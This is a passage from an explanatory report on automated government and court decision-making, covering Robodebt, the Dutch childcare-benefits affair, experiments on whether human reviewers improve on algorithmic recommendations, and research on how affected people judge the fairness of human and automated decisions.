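Replying made a difference for some people. The class action included about 202,000 people whose debts weren't based on averaging, mostly because officials had calculated them from payslips, bank statements and other information they had provided. The judge described that information as accurate and thought this group's claims for compensation were weak. Robodebt therefore produced some reasonably well-founded debts as well as a vast number of unfounded ones.

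The government used income averaging to claim at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. It later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for any of these debts. Some of those people will have been overpaid, though nobody seems to know how many, so the lack of a legal basis doesn't mean that every sum was wrong. Objectors told the court about hardship, shame at being branded cheats, and suicidal thoughts. One mother wrote that her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for a debt that she believed he didn't owe.

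### The reviews that didn't stop Robodebt

People who reviewed Robodebt's decisions often got them right. By the end of May 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. The government didn't appeal any of them to a court, which could have settled the question for everyone, and it kept the system running. Claimants who asked for review and reached the tribunal could have their own debts corrected, but the software kept making the same mistake about others.

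The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reviewed the whole programme in 2017 and concluded that it was lawful. But a government department had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that review, and that another intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015. It cleared four other people. Outside reviewers are easy to mislead when they depend on the people under review for the facts, whether or not those people use automated systems.

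The programme was also the largest part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, which gave officials a strong reason not to ask whether the debts were real. The judge in 2021 saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the system was unlawful, and thought a massive blunder was the better explanation. The later corruption findings make that explanation incomplete, though they concern only two people.

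Robodebt produced bad decisions but involved little of the over-reliance seen in the experiments, because its designers had removed the step where an official would look for better evidence. LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, reports that before Robodebt the government had averaged incomes "relatively seldom", usually by agreement.

In September 2019 the government's chief legal adviser concluded that aspects of the averaging broke social security law. Two months later the government conceded a test case. It then cancelled the averaged debts, promised to refund what it had collected, and paid a further A$112 million in the 2021 settlement. In July 2023 a royal commission reported that the scheme was "crude and cruel", as quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million to settle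 a renewed class action. The two officials found corrupt in 2026 are unlikely to face trial on the allegations, because the commission judged the admissible evidence too weak to refer them to prosecutors.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents an allowance towards childcare. It pays in advance, based on their expected income and hours of care, then checks the figures and reclaims any excess.

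From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk-classification model to select applications for checking. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. It scored each new application on details such as income and family circumstances and, for some years, on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official then examined the applications with the highest scores. This was decision support, much like Amsterdam's later Smart Check, but Amnesty International found in 2021 that the official was not told why an application had scored highly, and so did not know what to look for. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality in this way was discriminatory.

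Being selected was dangerous because the tax authority held that a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs had no right to any allowance. If a mother received 10,000 euros and owed the nursery 1,500 euros herself, but could document paying only 1,400, she had to repay all 10,000 euros rather than the small part that a proportionate rule would reclaim. This result came from officials' strict reading of the statute, not from a model. The country's highest administrative court upheld that reading for years before changing its position in October 2019.

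Those judges were independent, heard both sides and could overrule the tax authority. They were the kind of reviewers people usually have in mind when they demand human intervention. Until 2019, they upheld decisions that they later recognised as too harsh.

Much of the affair didn't involve the model. A special fraud team investigated childminding agencies and stopped allowances for whole groups of parents who used those agencies. In one case, the National Ombudsman found in 2017 that the authority had treated more than 200 families unfairly. Parents often couldn't find out which document was missing, and some who asked for their files received pages that officials had blacked out. These parents lost influence over their cases because officials withheld information. The authority was also under pressure to recover money. Parliament had demanded a crackdown after gangs from Bulgaria defrauded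 the allowance system, and the extra fraud work had to pay for itself.

It is impossible to give an error rate for the Dutch model. Roughly 70,000 parents had applied for recognition as victims by the deadline at the end of 2023, and the government has accepted more than 40,000 of them. But the accepted group includes parents whom the fraud team or ordinary checks had selected, and it leaves out people whom the model flagged and an official then cleared.

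In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee called the childcare benefits affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned a month later. Recognised victims receive at least 30,000 euros, and those who can show greater losses receive more. The authorities were still processing these larger claims in 2025, which required some parents who had struggled to document their childcare costs to document their losses as well.

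### What the computers contributed

These cases are weaker evidence than they first appear for the European Commission's 1992 fear that people would defer to machines. Dutch officials who received an unexplained score may have deferred to it, as may some of Michigan's examiners. But the worst mistakes came from rules that people had chosen: that failing to reply proves fraud, that income is constant, and that a parent who can't document 100 euros forfeits 10,000. A clerk applying the rules by hand would have charged the woman in the example the same 2,600 dollars.

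Computers did make it easy to apply those rules to very large numbers of people. An official working out each debt by hand would soon have come across casual workers whose payslips contradicted the averages, and might have objected. Michigan's staff seem to have provided a similar check before MiDAS, since their reluctance to accuse people was one reason for automating the work. Such checks are not reliable, however, as Dutch officials and judges dealt with parents' cases individually and still enforced the all-or-nothing rule for years.

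The Michigan judge saw nothing inherently wrong with using averaged wages to decide whom to investigate, but he thought that a finding of fraud based on those averages alone was neither fair nor impartial. Michigan's agency followed much the same principle when it reviewed its old cases. It asked employers for weekly wages and dropped the accusation if an employer didn't supply them. Missing information now counted against the agency instead of the claimant, and the agency didn't need better software to make this change.

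## Tests of human review in courts, clinics and public offices, 2016–2026

Investigators in Michigan, officials at the Dutch tax authority and the judges above them reviewed individual cases but let large numbers of bad decisions stand. Those programmes became notorious because review failed, so they are a poor guide to how often it works. Researchers have measured this more directly by comparing the decisions of people who may depart from a computer program's recommendation with what the program would have decided alone.

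In most of these tests, the reviewer did not improve on the program. In the clearest exceptions, the reviewer had relevant information that the program lacked.

### Predicting who will break bail conditions

At an American bail hearing, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person until trial. Many courts give the judge a risk assessment, a statistical score of how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) built a score about as accurate as those in use. They used records of defendants whom courts had released, so they knew who had later broken the conditions of their release.

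They recruited 554 members of the public online and showed each of them short profiles of 25 defendants. Participants estimated each defendant's probability of breaking the conditions, in steps of 10 percentage points, and some of them also saw the score. They earned more for better predictions, according to the formula

1 − (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 if the defendant broke the conditions and 0 if not. A perfect prediction earns 1, and a prediction of 50 percent always earns 0.75.

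| | People without the score | People with the score | The score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average result by the formula | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positives | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The score helped participants, but they would have done better by copying it. Only 23.7 percent of those who saw the score outperformed it over their 25 cases. Participants also judged their own performance poorly, since the more confident ones did worse.

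However, the experiment gave participants little chance to add anything to the model's prediction, because the profiles contained the five facts that the model used, plus race and gender. It was a fair test of whether people can improve a statistical prediction by looking at the same data, but an official who can telephone a claimant can gather more information.

Later the same year, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested whether a different presentation would help. They had 1,156 people make predictions about defendants and 732 predict whether borrowers would repay loans. The table gives average results, calculated with the same formula.

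| What participants saw | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| The score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The score, after making their own prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The score, and the true outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| *The score alone, without a person* | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Participants did best if they had to make their own prediction first. Telling them the actual outcome after each case made their predictions worse, apparently because a defendant either breaks the conditions or doesn't, and many participants responded by predicting 0 or 100 percent. Explaining which facts had raised or lowered the score made no significant difference to accuracy.

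The benefit of predicting first may be smaller for professionals, because an experienced judge should already know how often defendants break bail conditions. Participants who predicted first made better initial guesses than people who never saw any scores (0.772 against 0.750 for bail), so they had learned something from the scores on earlier cases. They may have learned only how common violations are. In the bail sample, 32.3 percent of defendants broke the conditions, and someone who answered "30 percent" every time would have averaged about 0.78, as good as the best group. People without the score did no better than someone who always answered "50 percent".

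Green and Chen also checked whether people relied on the score more when it was more accurate. Participants did so in only one of the ten combinations of task and presentation, the one that showed loan scores with explanations. In three of the five bail combinations, they relied on the score less when it was more accurate.

### Judges who override the score

Real bail judges have more information and practice than these participants had. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) that an algorithm could substantially outperform bail judges working without one. Their comparison did not show whether a judge and an algorithm together could do better than the algorithm alone.

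*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines pretrial decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant and frequently override it. The decisions date from October 2016 onwards, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

The quality of these overrides is hard to measure for two reasons. A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them misbehave, even if she is good at judging which defendants are riskier. And if she detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out how he would have behaved.

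Angelova and colleagues dealt with the first problem by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss a court date or are arrested again. The algorithm would release the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 14 of those would have missed a court date or been arrested again, the judge's choices led to two more cases of misconduct for the same number of releases.

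The judge will have detained some of those 80, so the researchers had to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so more lenient judges have released defendants with similar scores, and the researchers based their estimates on how those released defendants behaved.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than chance. The remaining 10 percent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

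The good and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked alike on paper. They had similar years of experience, although the good judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the good judges gave more weight than the weaker ones to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

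This is the best evidence that a human reviewer in a real public office can improve on a program's decisions, and that most reviewers don't. A court could improve its results by leaving discretion to the one judge in ten who does and restricting the rest, but this would be hard to do, because the court would need years of outcomes to identify that judge and the other judges would presumably object.

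The result also depends on bail judges having one main aim. The law in that city requires them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and researchers can count cases of misconduct afterwards. Someone deciding whether to remove a child from the parents must weigh several aims, so a similar gap between that person's decisions and a score might reflect considerations that the score leaves out.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

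Medicine allows a cleaner test, because researchers can give clinicians deliberately wrong advice. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, describes an experiment in which psychiatric clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients, with or without a program's recommendations. The two groups did about equally well, and both did worse than the program alone. In cases where a panel of experts judged the program wrong, clinicians who saw its recommendation did worse than those who didn't. Its correct recommendations presumably helped enough in other cases to make the two groups' overall results similar.

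In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy at every level of experience, but least among the most experienced radiologists.

The harm may not come from automation itself. Barot discusses another study in which doctors received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a person, although people had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but bad advice made diagnoses worse under either label. Barot suggests that the doctors may have been influenced because they saw the advice before forming their own opinion, rather than because they deferred to a machine. If so, replacing a program's recommendation with a colleague's would not solve the problem.

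Angelova and colleagues cite another experiment, in which an algorithm's predictions did not make professional radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information about the case. This fits the result for the judges, since people in both settings improved on their tools only if they had other information.

### More than a hundred experiments together

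Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of more than a hundred experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). Wilson, Swana and colleagues report the main findings in *Humanwashing* (2026). On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and the gains were in tasks that involved creating something. The combination beat both when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI when the AI was better.

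People who are better at a task than a program may also be better at recognising when it is wrong. If so, staff are least likely to improve on a program in the situation Bainbridge described, where their employer installed it because it outperformed them.

A growing gap between a program's accuracy alone and its accuracy with human review is a reason to doubt the reviewer's contribution, but it doesn't support Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to worse outcomes. Suppose an office replaces a program that is right 90 percent of the time with one that is right 99 percent of the time, and officials' review lowers the first to 88 percent and the second to 96. Review now lowers accuracy by three points instead of two, but claimants still get better decisions, so the gap is no reason to prefer the older program.

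Most of this evidence comes from experiments, many of which used volunteers instead of officials. In 2026, Wilson and colleagues were still proposing basic research on people who review AI decisions at work, including how often they override a system and how they understand their role.

### Which mistakes reviewers correct

A reviewer who misses small errors might still be worth having if she stops the worst ones. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes a 2021 experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova that tested this. They asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to use short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from other people, and the researchers made sure both sources gave nearly identical estimates.

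When the students had to accept the model's estimates unchanged, 66 percent preferred the model. Letting them adjust the estimates raised that share by 7 percentage points, but their adjustments made the estimates less accurate. They were less likely to adjust badly wrong estimates than slightly wrong ones, and when they did adjust the badly wrong ones, they tended to change them less.

This apparent over-reliance may have another explanation. A large error often means that the person is unusual, such as someone with a weak school record who did extremely well on the test. A student who reads the same record will also expect a poor result. If nothing in the profile revealed the error, the student did not over-rely on the estimate. Even so, a reviewer who is given only the data that the program used is least likely to notice the mistakes that matter most.

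Reviewers may also correct mistakes for some groups and not for others. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report Dutch experiments on one form of this, "selective adherence", which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Members of the public followed advice more often when it agreed with stereotypes about ethnic groups, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Civil servants in a later experiment did not. That experiment took place shortly after the childcare-benefits affair, which the researchers suspect had made officials more alert to discrimination. They also found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than an expert's, which is further evidence that people may defer to advice in general.

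Green and Chen found a related pattern in their first bail experiment. When the score was higher than people's typical guess, participants moved about two-thirds of the way towards it for Black defendants and about half of the way for white defendants. They also set the risk above the score in 30 percent of predictions about Black defendants and 22 percent of those about white defendants. Participants seem to have raised these predictions because of prior arrests and convictions, which were more common among Black defendants and which the score had already counted. Green and Chen did not find that participants raised them because of race itself. In the second experiment, making a prediction before seeing the score reduced both racial gaps by more than 70 percent.

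Albright (2023) found a similar effect in real courts, using a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Advice to be lenient widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because judges differed in how far they followed the recommendations.

An office also cannot count on its staff to reject a system that discriminates. In a European Commission Joint Research Centre experiment on hiring and lending, professionals in Germany and Italy were as likely to follow recommendations from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair.

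### Child-welfare staff who noticed faulty scores

The best-known success of human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which families to investigate. A program gives them a score that predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Supervisors are free to depart from the score.

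For a time, a technical fault caused the program to miscalculate some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones. Even Green, who is generally sceptical of human oversight, accepts that the staff overrode many of the program's errors.

The staff had an advantage over participants in most laboratory experiments, because the staff knew what the caller had alleged and could look at the family's history. A very low score for a family with a long and troubling record would probably have seemed odd to them.

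Reviewers can notice this kind of error more easily than some others because a miscalculated score may conflict with the file in front of them. If the program had given slightly high scores to every poor family, no single score would have looked strange. The staff's vigilance is good evidence that reviewers can protect people from a program's malfunctions, but weaker evidence that they can protect people from a badly designed program that is working as intended.

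### What an override rate can't show

The override rate is the share of a program's outputs that reviewers reject. It is easy to measure, so people often use it to judge whether review is genuine. As Green notes, European and British data protection authorities warn in their guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often.

A low override rate can mean different things. Suppose four benefits offices each handle 1,000 claims, and the official in each overrides the program 20 times, a rate of 2 percent.

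| Office | Program's mistakes | Mistakes that the files reveal | What the 20 overrides do | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | Correct 20 mistakes | 1,000 |
| B | 20 | 20 | Spoil 20 right results | 960 |
| C | 100 | 20 | Correct 20 mistakes | 920 |
| D | 100 | 70 | Correct 20 mistakes | 920 |

Office A has a good program and an excellent official. Office B has the same program, but its official overlooks every mistake and introduces 20 more. Office C has a much worse program, and its official does everything she can with the files she has. The official in office D over-relies on the program 50 times. Offices C and D also make the same number of correct decisions, so an auditor who knew both the override rate and the final accuracy could not tell which official was neglecting her files.

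A target for overrides could make decisions worse. If a regulator told office A to override 10 percent of results, its official would have to overturn 80 correct results as well as the 20 mistakes, and the office would make 920 correct decisions instead of 1,000.

High override rates are just as ambiguous. Green and Chen recount that from 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment, which recommended immediate release without bail money for 90 percent of defendants. Judges never granted this to more than about 35 percent. They may have had information that the score left out, or they may have been more cautious. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who more often overrode a recommendation system ended up with worse employees. They also cite research finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients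 do, perhaps because they know more.

How often judges follow a program's advice can also change for reasons unrelated to their opinion of the program. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Judges may follow the program because doing so protects them. Albright found that advice to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases, and thinks judges had less to fear from a mistaken decision if an algorithm had recommended it.

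To find out what overrides do, an office has to examine decisions, not just count overrides. For example, it could ask experienced officials to decide a random sample of old claims again without seeing the program's output. The sample would need to include claims on which the first official agreed with the program, since over-reliance doesn't appear in the list of overrides. The office could also measure attention by slipping test files with known errors into the normal workload, although staff who expect such files may read more carefully than usual.

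### Green's case against oversight laws

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other official documents from around the world that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful". Based on research of this kind, Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people.

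Restrictions on solely automated decisions don't cover most of the cases that worry the public, because a person already makes the final decision in courts and child-welfare offices. Discretion doesn't help much if people use it badly, as most bail judges do. Documents that ask for meaningful involvement generally call for reviewers who have the power to disagree, who understand the program and who consider all the relevant information. Green points out that judges already have the power to disagree. Explanations can make people trust a program more even when it is wrong. People who see a risk score give risk more weight than other considerations, often without noticing.

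Green then argues that these laws do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt bad programs. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion. The court knew of doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, but it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and if the score does change sentences, the judge's discretion has not removed the doubts about it.

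A human reviewer also gives the people in charge someone to blame. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false match by facial recognition software. The companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators had been careless, but their superiors chose to use such an inaccurate system.

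Green would make agencies justify a program before using it. They would have to show that it suits the decision and that any human review they propose works, and the public would have to approve. He thinks an agency that distrusts a program enough to expect frequent overrides should improve the program or drop it.

Green's account of the evidence is somewhat one-sided. Much of that evidence compares a person using a program with the program alone. But a court deciding whether to give its judges a score will want to know whether they decide better with it than without it, and participants in Green's own experiments usually decided better with one.

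His advice to fix the program or abandon it works for flaws somebody has already identified. It would not have helped Clara, the claimant whose violent former partner waited outside her appointments, because nobody had foreseen her reason.

The argument about false security is harder to answer. The students at ETH Zurich were more willing to use a model when they could adjust its advice, although their adjustments made the advice less accurate. Legislators might likewise be more willing to allow a model because people review its decisions, even if the review doesn't improve them. Green's proposal would at least require the agency to show that its reviewers catch errors, so that claimants don't have to find the failures themselves.

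### What makes review work better

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people sometimes catch machines' errors, although critics of human oversight are partly right. They propose four conditions for a reviewer to be effective. She must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be in control of her own actions, and want to reduce the risks to the people affected. Each condition rules out a familiar kind of token review, such as one where the reviewer has a stop button that doesn't work or a job too dull for anyone to pay attention to.

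Of the measures that the experiments and court studies suggest for meeting these conditions, giving reviewers independent information has the best support. The judges who beat the algorithm, the Allegheny staff and the radiologists who received contextual information all had such information. A benefits office could have its official speak to the claimant before deciding, so that the official isn't just rereading the program's data.

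Reviewers need the authority to override a system, but authority is not enough, since the 90 percent of judges who did worse than the algorithm had as much of it as the rest. Reviewers can also lack that authority in practice if, as Barot points out, people will blame them for departing from the system but not for following it. An employer that wants honest overrides must treat a reasonable override that turns out badly no more harshly than a reasonable acceptance that does.

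According to Barot, people who have to decide very quickly stay close to the program's suggestion. An office that installs a program to save labour will want to shorten reviews, and may leave reviewers too little time to be useful. But more time does little good if reviewers have nothing further to read and nobody to ask.

Teaching Skitka's students about automation bias helped them only partly. Angelova and colleagues suggest more specific training, in which judges could learn which facts outside the algorithm are worth considering, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail money. The best judges' descriptions of their own reasoning make this plausible, but the researchers did not test whether weaker judges could learn it.

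Feedback made people perform worse in Green and Chen's second experiment, even though it seems like an obvious remedy. In courts, feedback is also one-sided. A judge may hear about a man she released who then committed a crime, but she can never learn whether a man she detained would have come back to court. A benefits officer discovers few of her wrong refusals unless the claimants complain. Statistics over many cases would probably teach both of them more than individual outcomes do, and be less likely to frighten them into harsher decisions.

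Asking reviewers to reach their own view before they see the program's output helped modestly with both bail and loan predictions. This is easy to arrange in principle, but reviewers must do the whole task by hand for every case, which removes much of the reason for buying the program.

Another approach is to send people only the cases where they are likely to help. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that produce a set of possible answers instead of one, guaranteed to include the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 95 percent. The program decides if the set contains a single answer, and a person chooses if it contains several. For certain tasks, this has been more accurate than letting people choose freely.

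The benefits office could use such a system with "suspend" and "pay" as the possible answers. With a 95 percent guarantee, it would probably send Clara's case to an official, because 20 of every 100 people with her profile have a good reason for missing appointments. If only two in 100 had one, the program would probably suspend her benefits without human review. The system refers only cases in which the program's own data leave room for doubt, so Clara would probably not get a human review when those data seem conclusive, which is when she most needs one.

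## What decision-subjects object to and what gives them influence, 2018–2026

Researchers who tested human review mostly counted correct decisions and didn't ask the people affected, who tend to prefer a human decision-maker. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier experiments, people usually considered human decision-makers fairer than fully automated ones.

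Someone who asks for a human may want a better outcome, a chance to be heard, or a human decision for its own sake. Anna, who had no excuse for her missed appointments, might hope an official will be easier to persuade than a program. Clara wants to tell someone about her violent former partner, and a program that could understand what she said might satisfy her. Another claimant might want a person to decide even if she had nothing to say and expected to lose, and only this last wish strictly requires an official.

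### What people object to

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues asked 19 people in a British city to think aloud about 15 invented cases. In each, a computer made an unwelcome decision about a loan, a promotion, a car insurance premium, a seat on an overbooked flight or a frozen bank account. In one case, Sarah has driven for 17 years and her only accident wasn't her fault, but she doesn't get the cheapest insurance. In one version of this case, the insurer explains the decision by citing a similar customer, Claire, who had an accident the following year.

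Some participants disliked the manner of the decision. One complained that there was "no sense of negotiation", and another called the computer rude. Others, including the participant who gave the paper its title, rejected the use of statistics about other people. Many thought the computer had missed something, and one pointed out that a man who hadn't repaid his loan might have become terminally ill. But some accepted a refusal if it came with a realistic way to get a different answer, such as asking for a smaller loan.

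Only some of these complaints are specific to machines. A bank clerk who read the same form would know just as little about the applicant. Binns and colleagues tested only unfavorable decisions made by computers, so their results can't show how much people resented the use of a computer rather than the outcome. They also dropped a standard question about whether people had been able to express their views, because it was hard to interpret for an imaginary encounter with a computer.

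In an online experiment, 325 people rated 12 of the cases. Groups saw different kinds of explanation, or none, but this made little difference to how fair people thought the decisions were. Another 65 people saw four kinds of explanation side by side for the same applicant and tended to give the lowest ratings to comparisons with a similar customer, like the one between Sarah and Claire. People therefore have preferences about explanations, but may not notice them when they see only one kind, as most claimants would.

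Min Kyung Lee's *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018) compared how people saw four managerial decisions when made by algorithms and by human managers. Participants found algorithms about as fair as managers at assigning and scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating staff, which they thought needed human skills. Some also valued the recognition that a manager's decision could bring. That is close to wanting a human to decide regardless of skill, since praise from software means little to most people.

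### How far the outcome drives the answers

In *AI Decision Making with Dignity?* (2022), Sarah Bankins and colleagues varied the outcome as well as the decision-maker across six kinds of personnel decision. People generally felt more respected when a human rather than an AI system made the decision, and when the decision went their way. On some measures, they preferred good news from an AI system to bad news from a human.

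People's reports of being treated with dignity therefore partly reflect their satisfaction with the result. The reports can still be sincere, because a promotion is itself a sign of respect. But an employer could raise its scores for respectful treatment by promoting more people, without listening to any of them.

The online ratings that Binns and colleagues collected fit this pattern. People's ratings of how fair a process was correlated at 0.69 with their ratings of how deserved the result was, but only at 0.40 with their understanding of the decision. An earlier review of research on human decisions put the first correlation at 0.48. People may judge the process by its result or the result by the process, and a correlation can't show which.

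Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, propose that people want control over a decision because it improves their chances of a favourable outcome, and that they expect a human reviewer to be easier to influence than an algorithm. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants also valued contact with the reviewer because it gave them influence and helped ensure understanding.

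Clara and Anna would both prefer a reviewer they could influence. Clara would give a true and relevant reason, whereas Anna might make one up. A preference for human reviewers is therefore poor evidence that humans decide better, because people who deserve to lose have as much reason to want a human reviewer.

### A hearing before a machine

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested the effect of a hearing more directly. They gave each of 1,710 Americans a story about John Smith, a 25-year-old who wants a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. John loses in every version, but they randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decides, whether he has a hearing, and whether anyone can follow the reasoning. At a hearing before the algorithm, he speaks to a computer that transcribes his words.

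Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Replacing the human with an algorithm lowered the average rating by 0.47 points, while a hearing raised it by 0.30 and understandable reasoning by 0.31. The effect of replacing the human didn't differ significantly between the camera case and the prison sentence case. This is surprising given Lee's results, but all of John's cases were formal disputes, and none was as routine as setting a work schedule.

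The researchers then repeated the bail story with 5,086 people. The table gives average ratings calculated from their statistical model, combined across decisions with and without understandable reasoning.

| | Human judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |

People rated both the algorithm and the human judge as fairer when they offered a hearing, but they still rated an algorithm with a hearing as less fair than a human without one. An algorithm that offered both a hearing and understandable reasoning was rated about as fair as a human judge who offered neither, an effect Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". The result is useful for courts that now decide on paper and give opaque reasons, but less so for courts that already hold proper hearings, because participants still preferred the human when both judges offered the same procedure.

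Since John always lost, a more favourable result can't explain why a hearing seemed fairer. But participants may still have cared whether the result was right. They read that a hearing allowed the judge or algorithm to assess John's credibility and emotions, so they probably thought it would lead to a better-informed decision. To find out whether people value a hearing for its own sake, researchers would need to offer one that everyone knew couldn't affect the result. They would also need some stories in which John wins, to learn whether people who get what they want still care about having a say.

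Chen and colleagues also estimated what caused the gap between the human and algorithmic judges. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 percent of it, although the stories described both kinds of judge as highly accurate, and beliefs about thoroughness accounted for 27 percent. The belief that the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12 percent, and John's having a good opportunity to put his case accounted for only 2 percent.

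The researchers had human and algorithmic judges hold hearings equally often, so hearings could explain little of the difference between them, and that last figure doesn't measure how much people care about being heard. Both kinds of judge got higher ratings when they held hearings, which is better evidence that hearings matter. The percentages also depend on strong assumptions that the researchers couldn't check, and they leave part of the gap unexplained. Some of the unexplained part may be a preference for a human as such.

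An opinion feature in The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges cannot give people the feeling that someone has listened to their argument, because they only compute. The volunteers evidently saw some value in a hearing before a machine. But none of them had to plead with a computer for their own freedom, and people who did might agree with the magazine.

### Whether a human in the process reassures people

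Offices usually combine a program with an official. In the 2025 study from Delft, Yurrita and colleagues tested this arrangement using Amsterdam's plan for an algorithm to detect illegal holiday rentals. They first interviewed 21 people who let out their properties, then showed 223 online participants a scenario in which the city used either a program alone or a program with a human. They also varied whether the program followed fixed rules or calculated probabilities, and whether its data were public.

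Participants considered a program and a human together more able and more benevolent, and perhaps more honest, than the program alone. Those who thought better of the decision-maker's ability and integrity also thought the process was fairer. The researchers found no clear effect from the type of program or the source of its data alone. Whether participants agreed with the city's holiday rental policy also seems to have affected how fair they found the process, so some complaints about a program may be complaints about the rule it enforces.

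In two earlier, less encouraging studies, people did not see human supervision as significantly fairer than full automation. In one, a human supervised every decision, and in the other, from the Delft group itself, a human supervised only the decisions the program was uncertain about.

Studies of courts have found a stronger effect. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people in two experiments about sentencing, bail and arbitration. According to a seminar notice from the Dutch law journal NJB, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the design included both thorough and brief review by the human judge. Letting a judge review the algorithm's recommendation eliminated the fairness gap between human and AI judges, even if the judge gave the recommendation minimal scrutiny. This held fully for white and conservative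 participants but only partly for Black liberals. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found that people viewed joint human–AI decisions much as they viewed human ones.

These results could mean that people want a human involved, however little the human does. Or participants may have assumed that even a quick human review would catch the worst mistakes. The evidence from bail judges and the ETH Zurich students gives little support to that assumption, so some of the reassurance is probably unwarranted.

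Individual reasons can reassure people, as human involvement does. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, found that when public authorities gave sufficiently individual reasons for their decisions, the perceived fairness of automated decisions improved more than that of human ones, closing most of the gap between them.

### Feeling disrespected and being wronged

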